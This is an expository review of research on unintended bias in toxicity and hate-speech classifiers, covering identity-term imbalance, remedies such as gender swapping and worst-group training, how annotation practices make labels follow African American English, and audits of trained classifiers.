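In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied an imbalance that already existed in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of the comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic. A network trained on the comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

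To correct this, they added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. They balanced the data separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random article passages. They trained each version ten times.

They tested the models on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all ___". For each term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and summed the differences. The targeted passages cut the sum by 29%, while the random ones raised it by 5%. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, though most of the variation between terms remained. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

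Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, worked with 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism, on which a classifier had learned to treat "You are a good woman" as sexist. They tested three remedies:

- Gender swapping adds a copy of the training data in which male and female terms trade places.
- Debiased embeddings replace the network's initial word vectors with vectors from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes.
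- Pretraining on a less biased source means training first on a larger set of 60,000 abusive and ordinary tweets.

The table gives results for one of the recurrent networks. The gaps are between its results on template sentences about men and on those about women. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random abusive text higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

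| Remedy | False positive gap | False negative gap | AUC, template sentences | AUC, original tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.4 | 30.1 | 0.633 | 0.887 |
| Debiased embeddings | 27.0 | 27.4 | 0.658 | 0.882 |
| Gender swapping | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.657 | 0.879 |
| Both of these | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.873 |
| All three | 5.9 | 8.1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |

Gender swapping accounted for most of the reduction in the gaps between error rates on sentences about men and women. The classifier in the fourth row had nearly equal error rates for the two groups, but it was about equally bad at judging both. Its AUC of 0.667 means that it ranked a harmless sentence above an abusive one a third of the time. Adding the larger dataset made it much better at the templates but slightly widened the gaps.

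Park and colleagues also found larger false positive gaps in networks that concentrate on a few prominent words, but the choice of data mattered far more. When they trained the same network designs on the 60,000 tweets alone, no gap exceeded 4.5 points. The researchers who collected the sexism data had searched for terms such as "feminazi", which helps explain why words for women appeared so often in examples labeled sexist.

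A third approach trains a model to keep its answer when someone replaces words with near-synonyms. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tried it on news comments that mention gender or sexual orientation. For a convolutional network, it cut the summed error differences from 0.508 to 0.184, but AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.913. For BERT, a network that Google pretrained on large amounts of text, the sum fell from 0.553 to 0.286 with no loss of AUC. (Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that such sums ignore quality: a model that missed every toxic comment would have no gap in true positive rates.)

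Dialect has no single word that a developer could swap. The developer could still add harmless texts by under-represented speakers, as Liu and colleagues did, but would need to know who wrote each text and have someone label it.

### Predictions more skewed than the data

A model can exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's predictions. Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification and measure it as the increase in the share of the gender that was more common in the training data, which for cooking was a 17-point increase for women. The average increase was 5.0 points over all activities and 7.2 points for those in which one gender made up at least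 70% of the training examples.

A model can amplify bias even if it has learned the probabilities correctly. If 67% of cooks in the data are women and a photograph gives no clue to the cook's gender, a model that always chooses the likelier answer will predict "woman" every time. The same can happen with text. In *Bias in Bios*, women made up a smaller share of the surgeons the occupation classifier identified than of the surgeons in the data.

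Zhao and colleagues' remedy adjusts all the predictions together so that each activity's gender ratio stays within five points of the training ratio. It reduced the average amplification for activities by 40.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it doesn't correct the imbalance already in the training data because it uses the training ratio as its target.

### Large networks that memorise exceptions

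Reweighting should cancel a skew like the 4:1 split, but Liu and colleagues saw little benefit. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also saw little, as their weights lowered the convolutional network's summed differences only from 0.508 to 0.505. The networks may have been too large for reweighting to help. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, and once its loss on an example is close to zero, multiplying that loss by 2.5 makes little difference.

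In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men were rare in the photographs, and the training gave more weight to rare combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest network was wrong on 25.6% of the test photographs in its worst group. The largest networks made no mistakes on the training photographs, but they had in effect memorised the blond men in them, and were wrong on more than 60% of the test photographs of blond men, their worst group. Their average error was still lower than the smallest network's.

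A simulation helped explain why. Each of 3,000 examples had noisy clues to the label and much clearer clues to an irrelevant attribute, which matched the label 90% of the time. A large model could fit the data by learning the noisy clues and memorising every example where they pointed to the wrong label. It could memorise less by using the attribute, because only the 10% of exceptions would then need memorising. The large models used the attribute, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the irrelevant clues with noise, or made all four groups the same size, large models did better than small ones.

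Discarding data to balance the groups worked, although reweighting failed. A large model trained on a balanced subset containing less than 5% of the examples did about as well as a small model trained on all of them. Two forms of balanced training that seem equivalent can therefore have very different effects on a large network.

These experiments don't establish why reweighting helped so little with text. Liu and colleagues ended training once validation accuracy stopped improving, possibly before their networks had memorised anything. Sagawa and colleagues point out that their simulated groups differ only in label and attribute, whereas one real group may also have noisier labels than another.

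### Pretraining, size and luck

Larger models don't always do worse on small groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks of many sizes without reweighting and found that increasing size never hurt performance on the worst group. Their text experiment, which had no social groups, used BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Larger pretrained versions did better on the worst group, while size made little difference without pretraining. This is compatible with the earlier result, since Sagawa and colleagues found that models trained without reweighting did badly on the worst group at every size.

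Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, studied social groups, but again as groups mentioned in the text. They trained 14 pretrained models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, to detect toxic text. They compared false positive and false negative rates between texts that mention religion, race or gender and texts that don't, and used the larger of the two gaps as their measure. Larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak (−0.36 on one dataset and −0.19 on the other), so size accounts for about 13% and 4% of the variation. The models also differed in design and pretraining data, so even this small effect is hard to attribute to size.

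Changing only the random seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from, moved one large model's gap for religion between 0.11 and 0.30, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and harmless texts) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a remedy. On the larger dataset, more training data kept narrowing the gap after accuracy had stopped improving, but on the smaller one the gap went up and down.

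Baldini and colleagues also narrowed gaps after training by adjusting the scores differently for each group. For BERT, this cut the gap for religion from 0.18 to 0.08. The method is related to the separate thresholds discussed earlier, and it requires knowing which group each text belongs to.

Newer and larger models still react to identity terms. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) filled 333 templates with the names of seven groups and compared the scores within each template. All the detectors gave higher hate scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to those about women and disabled people. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, was less biased than the 1-billion version. The most biased detector was ToxDect-roberta, whose developers had trained it specifically to reduce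 bias. On average, naming Black people raised its score by 33.9 points.

### Finding a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which link to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search in three steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
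2. A program tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label, and keeps those that pass again on a separate part of the data.
3. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning that determines the label, and a second language model checks the edits. The classifier's change in probability shows whether it was using the pattern.

They applied the method to CivilComments, a collection of online comments annotated for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set of this kind. The method selected ten patterns from 1,695 proposals. Six contained identity words, which together covered six of the benchmark's eight identities. Removing words for race or ethnicity lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 percentage points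 on average, and removing words for sexual orientation lowered it by 49.4. These figures overstate the effect of any one pattern, because the edits removed all the selected patterns in a text at once.

The third step matters because a classifier may ignore a link that is strong in the data. In tests on a sentence-pair task, neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used the pattern most strongly linked to a label. RoBERTa also ignored three patterns that BERT used. An imbalance in a dataset is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but each model has to be tested.

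The test still does not separate spurious patterns from legitimate ones. The largest effect on CivilComments came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points, but an insult is a sound reason to call a comment toxic. Somebody has to decide which patterns are spurious, as Eisenstein's argument about restaurant reviews implied.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method can't find shortcuts based on style or topic, because every pattern must be a line of code. This limit is more serious for bias about speakers. The method could look for a spelling such as "goin", but it couldn't check whether a whole message is in AAE.

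### Training for the worst-off group

Researchers usually divide CivilComments into 16 cells (toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities) and report the accuracy in the worst cell. With ordinary training, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT correctly classified 92.6% of all comments but only 59.0% of those in its worst cell.

One direct remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to minimise the loss of whichever group's loss is currently highest. Another is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from the patterns their method had found, so they did not need identity annotations. The table gives accuracy in the worst-performing cell.

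| Training method | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retraining the final layer on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Retraining the whole network on balanced groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Penalising worst-group error and reliance on the patterns | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Removing the patterns from the vector | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Retraining the final layer worked best, slightly exceeding the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups. BERT's overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Since the encoder stayed fixed, its vectors must already have contained the information needed to do better, and the original final layer had weighted it badly. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining did not help, as its worst cell was even worse than BERT's before retraining.

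The lowest of 16 figures is a noisy measure, and a model can raise it by changing how readily it answers "toxic". Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied this problem using Gemma 3 12B, a language model given a written instruction to classify comments. They used balanced accuracy within each group to avoid rewarding a model only for becoming stricter or more lenient. Under the initial instruction, balanced accuracy was lowest for comments mentioning white people, at 66.5%.

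Marchenko and Somov then tried 36 other instructions, most of them written by automatic optimisers. The best raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 would gain on average by chance if none were truly better. The worst group's score can also understate a real improvement. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one instruction raised the score for Amharic, initially the worst, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst group's score rose by only 2.4. Across the three benchmarks, four optimised instructions significantly helped the group that had started out worst, but none did so with two other language models.

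All these error counts also depend on the labels, and Baldini and colleagues disagreed with some of the labels when they read through some of their toxicity data.

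## Annotation studies of how labels come to follow dialect

Balanced training doesn't reliably correct biased labels, because it leaves the labels unchanged. Conditioning on dialect can make the bias worse. If annotators label harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, a classifier that is also given the dialect can learn more precisely whose tweets to flag.

### Two datasets in which labels follow dialect

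Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. In the Davidson corpus, at least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. In the Founta corpus, five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used a topic model by Blodgett and colleagues to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE, then correlated that probability with each label.

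| Corpus | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | None | 53,851 | −0.307 |

They then checked whether a single word was responsible, by dropping all the tweets that contained a given word and recalculating. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was "hateful", which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the variant of the n-word that is common in AAE. (The correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.376.)

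A recurrent network trained on each corpus made very different mistakes in the two dialects. Each rate below is a share of the tweets that annotators had given some other label.

| Wrongly labelled as | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive (Davidson) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Neither (Davidson) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Abusive (Founta) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| None (Founta) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

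The Davidson network's accuracy was 94.3% on AAE tweets and only 87.5% on White-aligned ones. The AAE accuracy is compatible with the 46.3% false positive rate only if very few AAE tweets lacked the "offensive" label. The network was wrong on 5.7% of AAE tweets, and 5.7 / 46.3 is about 12%, so annotators must have called at least about 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A network trained on very few harmless AAE tweets has little chance to learn to recognize them. This is the same problem of different label rates, but here nobody skewed the data on purpose.

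The networks showed the same pattern on new tweets. The one trained on the Davidson corpus gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAE tweets in the Blodgett corpus and 18.5% for White-aligned ones. On tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for White users. The survey comparison is useful because it doesn't rely on a dialect detector. Its smaller gap makes sense because many African Americans tweet in AAE only some of the time, or never.

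Sap and colleagues call these results bias on the assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They state this assumption in a footnote and add that testing it would require a deep understanding of norms about profane and toxic speech. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept every number above and conclude only that labels are correlated with dialect.

### Telling annotators who is speaking

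In their next experiment, Sap and colleagues avoided the assumption by having different people label the same tweets. They took 1,351 tweets from the two corpora and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others were also told either that an AI system had classified it as African American English or that its author was "likely Black/African American". Giving annotators such information before they label is called priming. Five workers labelled each tweet in each condition.

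The table shows how annotators answered when asked whether AAE tweets could offend anyone. In the mean, "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No priming | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Dialect priming | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Race priming | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

Telling annotators about the speaker changes their labels, even though the text stays the same. It's less clear whether the primed labels are better.

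One difficulty is that the primed workers received more than the speaker's dialect or race. Their instructions also described the suffix "-ass" and one form of the n-word as harmless in AAE. The race-priming page included solved examples, such as a Black speaker's "I got my black ass handed to me", marked as not toxic, and a warning that workers might get fewer tasks if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Some workers may have learned something about AAE, while others may simply have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

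About three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues point out that people's wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. The question about personal offence gives a hint of this. Race priming lowered its mean from 0.33 to 0.25, but dialect priming lowered it only to about 0.30, which was not a significant change. Both sets of instructions explained the same words, so knowledge alone doesn't obviously account for the difference. (It could also be chance.)

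The published priming results cover only AAE tweets. If priming made workers more lenient towards everyone, it may not have narrowed the gap between dialects. The experiment also did not test whether primed workers excused tweets that AAE speakers would find offensive.

The statistical evidence is also a little weak. The 110 unprimed workers rated an average of about 61 tweets each, so one unusually strict person could affect dozens of ratings. Sap and colleagues report an ordinary t test, which doesn't account for this. They also describe separate sets of workers for the three conditions, but don't say whether workers were assigned at random. The 11-point fall is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely, but a repeat with random assignment, neutral instructions and tweets in both dialects would be much more convincing.

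The closest thing to a replication is an experiment with invented posts, described in Davidson (2025), *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*. In it, 1,854 US adults each saw 15 pairs of posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied at random in their slurs, topic, and the user's race and gender. Davidson analyses how long people took to choose, but not whose posts they chose. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, which also uses paired comparisons, reports that GPT-4o's decisions matched human judgments, particularly on the norms for reclaimed slurs. This suggests that people judge the same slur differently depending on who uses it, which supports the general idea behind race priming but doesn't test whether people misread AAE.

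*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still cites the 2019 experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. The experiment supports that claim, but it can't show how much of the problem comes from annotation.

### Annotators' beliefs and race

Annotators may misread AAE because they lack knowledge of it, or because they dislike it or its speakers. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of the second explanation. They had 641 crowdworkers rate 15 posts, of which five were in AAE, five were anti-Black and five contained swearwords, with no overlap between the categories. The workers then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

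Workers who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). They rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09), but no attitude significantly predicted how offensive workers found those posts. Racist beliefs account statistically for about a third of the variation in the racism ratings of anti-Black posts and under 1% for AAE posts (the squared correlations). Black and White workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, though Sap and colleagues had expected them to.

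Those five AAE posts contained no vulgar words. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, the AAE posts could include swearwords and reclaimed slurs. Unlike in the first study, conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The difference was larger for posts with the AAE variant of the n-word, where the coefficient for conservatism on the racism rating was 0.47, compared with 0.21 for AAE posts in general. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings fell just short of significance. These results suggest that annotators with different attitudes disagree more about a few words in AAE than about the dialect itself.

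Comparing annotators with one another can't reveal a mistake they all make. If every worker had taken "his ass" for an insult, the annotators' beliefs would not have predicted the error. The small correlations therefore don't show that the AAE ratings were fair. Black annotators also may not speak AAE, and Sap and colleagues note that attitudes to it vary among Black Americans.

They also compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them (p = 0.056). They call this a pilot study, and the difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence of whose views the tool had learned.

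### Annotators from the group concerned

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested whether recruiting members of the group as raters produces better labels. They used 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of them chosen for mentioning African Americans or LGBTQ people. Every comment received labels from five African American raters, five LGBTQ raters and a control pool of five raters who were neither.

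On average, the African American and control pools were almost equally likely to call a comment toxic. The control pool's odds of doing so were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, which is not a significant difference. The control pool was less likely to label comments as threats (0.71 times the odds) and identity attacks (0.94 times), but slightly more likely to label them as insults (1.07 times).

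Although the two pools' overall averages were similar, their mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4% of comments. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about 50% of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Two random groups of five people would also sometimes differ by a point, so identity can't account for all of the 12.4%. But the recruiter kept only the people who scored best on a screening test about toxicity, which may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from.

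*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found more disagreement. It used posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, and collected three ratings of each post from members of the group and three from non-members. Members and non-members reached different labels on 27.5% of posts. Usually non-members saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw.

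Annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so non-members were guessing at other people's reactions. That makes the members' labels a more natural standard here than in a task that asks for the annotator's own opinion. But each post had only three ratings from each side, and agreement among annotators was only moderate, so two sets of three members would have disagreed on some posts too.

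Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model on different versions of the labels and tested it against the members' labels. Before training, its accuracy was 64.3%.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Non-members only | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of both | 74.9% |
| Members only | 75.2% |

Training on members' labels beat training on the majority vote by only 0.3 points, or two of the 669 test posts, even though testing on members' labels favored it. The majority vote may have done well because half the voters were members, a far larger share than an ordinary crowd would include.

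The two studies show that recruiting annotators by identity changes some labels, in directions that depend on the group and the question. Neither study measured bias against speakers. The groups are those that the comments mention, and the *ModelCitizens* posts have no human speakers because a language model wrote them.

### What the task asks and what annotators can see

The on-screen layout of the task can also change the label a tweet gets. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) drew 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus and randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts. All the annotators read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language.

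| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensiveness first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensiveness | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Whole batch for offensiveness, then again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

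The layout affected the classifiers too. Kern and colleagues trained BERT on each set of labels and compared the predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On offensiveness, the four models trained on labels from the multi-screen layouts had alphas of 0.86 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.68 to 0.75 with the one-screen model. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, because it takes fewer clicks.

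They did not break the results down by dialect, so the layout may affect AAE and White-aligned tweets equally. Someone could check this by running a dialect detector over the tweets in the published dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, which also includes the annotators' race and party.

The wording of the question probably matters more than the layout. In the priming experiment, unprimed workers rated AAE tweets 0.33 on average for offending them personally and 0.55 for possibly offending anyone. That difference is twice the effect of priming. Annotators who are asked whether a tweet could offend anyone will therefore mark many more AAE tweets as offensive, even if few of them are offended themselves.

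Label definitions can have a similar effect. Annotators of the original Davidson corpus could not mark a tweet as both hateful and offensive, a rule that Kern and colleagues considered too restrictive. Under this rule, "offensive" is the obvious category for a tweet that contains a strong word but expresses no hatred, so annotators could easily give that label to a friendly AAE tweet containing "ass".

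Annotators usually see a text without knowing who wrote it or what came before. The people who labelled Perspective's training data worked this way, according to Sap and colleagues. With no other information, an annotator may have to judge by the words alone, and so treat a reclaimed slur like a hostile one. More context does not always make annotators more lenient, though. When Suvarna and colleagues surrounded posts with comments written by GPT-4o, the changes in label tended towards "toxic" for posts about Black people, Muslims and women, and towards "not toxic" for the other groups. Members and non-members came closer together on posts about Black and Asian people and moved further apart on the rest. (Real conversations might have different effects.)

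### How tweets enter the data, and how votes become labels

Careful annotators can still produce labels that follow dialect if the tweets they receive are unrepresentative. Hate speech is rare, so researchers search for it with lists of words. The Davidson corpus started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary, and annotators labelled 77% of its tweets offensive. The list also contains "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", whose main meanings are harmless.

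Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search terms are one swearword and "yankees", and that annotators treat both dialects alike. They label 80% of the tweets with the swearword offensive, and none of the tweets with "yankees". If the swearword brought in 90% of the collected AAE tweets but only 40% of the collected SAE tweets, annotators will label 72% of the AAE tweets and 32% of the SAE tweets offensive. This gap comes entirely from the search, so it doesn't measure how often either group is offensive on Twitter.

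Perspective's scores suggest that something like this happened. They correlated with AAE at 0.31 in the Davidson corpus and 0.45 in the Founta corpus, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from the Blodgett corpus. The annotators of the first two corpora didn't influence Perspective's scores, so the choice of tweets must explain much of the difference. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a correlation also tends to shrink when AAE and toxic tweets are rarer.

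In a third popular dataset, by Waseem and Hovy, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could score well on this dataset by recognising how a few people write, and if those people share a dialect, it will learn to associate the dialect with the label.

The last step is to combine several annotators' votes into one label, usually by majority. Voting reduces random mistakes but strengthens any tendency that most annotators share. If each annotator has a 60% chance of calling an AAE tweet offensive and a 40% chance of calling an SAE tweet offensive, the gap between the dialects is 20 points. A majority vote of three independent annotators changes the rates to 65% and 35%, and a vote of five changes them to 68% and 32%, nearly doubling the gap.

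Majority voting can also overrule the annotators who understand the text best. If one annotator in five speaks AAE and recognises a phrase as harmless, while the other four take it for an insult, a majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators will label the phrase offensive about 90% of the time. Sap and colleagues recommend that researchers model the spread of annotators' ratings instead of reducing them to one label, and Kern and colleagues trained on every individual rating.

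### Mistakes and disagreements

An annotator who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood the sentence, and would presumably change the label after learning more about AAE. Language models used as annotators seem to make similar mistakes, since 18 of the 19 models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* rated AAE texts as more toxic than their SAE counterparts. But an annotator may know exactly how AAE speakers use the n-word and still think that a platform should remove it, and more information about the dialect won't necessarily change that judgment.

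Members of the same community can disagree in this way. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to annotate posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed, with 100 posts per slur. Across all the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a slur against gay people and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement on the n-word was therefore barely better than chance.

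The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the community and if the author did not. Agreement was low in both cases too, with an alpha of 0.18 for insiders and 0.15 for outsiders. In interviews, annotators linked their views to their upbringing and experiences. The sample is tiny, came from networks of AI researchers, and included some people whose first language isn't English. Low agreement can also mean that the posts were too ambiguous to judge. Still, unfamiliarity with the reclaimed use of the word probably doesn't explain these results.

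For every slur except the b-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers that assumed an outsider had written the post. A classifier that receives the speaker's group would need training labels from annotators who also knew the group to learn to score insiders and outsiders differently. Ordinary datasets don't have such labels.

Mistakes and disagreements therefore call for different remedies. A developer can reduce mistakes before training by explaining the dialect to annotators or recruiting people who speak it. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a review of the field, suggests combining such annotation work with methods that debias the model. Where informed annotators still disagree, the model can't determine from the speaker's dialect which of them is right. At best, it can estimate how many people would object or, if it also receives the annotators' attributes, which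 people would. The platform then has to decide whose objections are enough to remove a post.

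## Audits of trained classifiers and language models

An auditor feeds texts to a trained model and compares the outputs. This doesn't require the training data or the model's weights, so outsiders can audit commercial tools they couldn't otherwise study.

Audits use two main designs. One compares natural texts, such as tweets, by speakers from different groups. This measures how a model treats what people actually write, but the groups may also differ in their topics and in how often they swear. The other uses matched pairs, two versions of the same text that differ only in a cue to the speaker's group, such as a name or a dialect. Matching removes differences in topic, but somebody has to write the second version, and real speakers might never phrase it that way.

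### Five classifiers and one collection of tweets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a separate logistic regression classifier on each of five sets of annotated tweets, including the Davidson and Founta corpora, using words and short phrases as features. They chose a simple design because they expected any bias to come from the data rather than the classifier.

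They then ran the classifiers on tweets from the Blodgett corpus by users who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in White-aligned English. The table shows how often each classifier gave a tweet a particular label.

| Training data | Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
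| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The only clear reversal was for racism, a label that the classifier almost never used. Most of the training examples labeled racist were anti-Muslim rather than anti-Black. Feminist and anti-racism activists annotated the dataset in the last row, yet the classifier trained on it still labeled AAE tweets sexist twice as often. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on two of the same corpora showed similar gaps.

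These are rates of flagging, not of error, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. Even a perfect classifier would produce a gap if one set of tweets contained more abuse than the other. Davidson and colleagues expected White-aligned tweets to contain more racism, if anything, but accept that they can't rule out a real difference. The topic model that sorted the tweets by dialect relies on word frequencies, so a swearword could both make a tweet count as AAE and get it flagged.

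### How much of the gap comes from swearing

Davidson and colleagues also compared how classifiers label African American English (AAE) and White-aligned tweets that contain the same word. The AAE variant of the n-word appears in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the White-aligned ones. Among tweets with that word, the classifier trained on the Davidson corpus labelled 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of the White-aligned tweets. The classifier therefore flags more than 99% of tweets containing the word in both groups, which harms AAE speakers more because they use it 15 times as often.

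The result was different for tweets containing the b-word, which make up 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of White-aligned ones. The classifier trained on the Founta corpus labelled nearly all of these tweets hateful or abusive, but it applied the harsher label, "hateful", to 7.4% of the AAE ones and 2.7% of the White-aligned ones.

These two words can't explain most of the overall gap. If no tweet contained both words and the classifier flagged every tweet with either, the words would account for flags on 3.95% of AAE tweets and 0.65% of White-aligned ones, a difference of 3.3 points. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus flagged 22.2% and 8.4%, a difference of 13.8 points. About three-quarters of the gap must come from something else, which could be other swearwords, different topics or harmless features of the dialect.

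In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of swearing from that of grammar. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson corpus and another on the Founta corpus, then ran both on 50,000 tweets in African American English (AAE). They then replaced the swearwords in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

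| Training data | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta | Hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta | Abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Swearwords caused many of the flags, but most of the reworded tweets were still flagged. Some of the replacements had failed. Harris and colleagues read 50 reworded tweets and found that only 78% had lost all their swearwords and kept their meaning. Other tweets may have been rude even without the swearwords.

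They also searched all 50,000 tweets for four kinds of AAE grammar, including "he be" for a habit and "ain't" for negation. For the three kinds found in more than 1,000 tweets each, the classifier trained on the Davidson corpus labelled 27.9% to 28.7% of the tweets offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the tweets. Harris and colleagues conclude that these kinds of grammar have little impact on the classifier's labels. But the comparison group was also strongly AAE, so the comparison can't show how the classifier would label the same tweets rewritten in SAE. Their list of markers also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which are common in most casual English.

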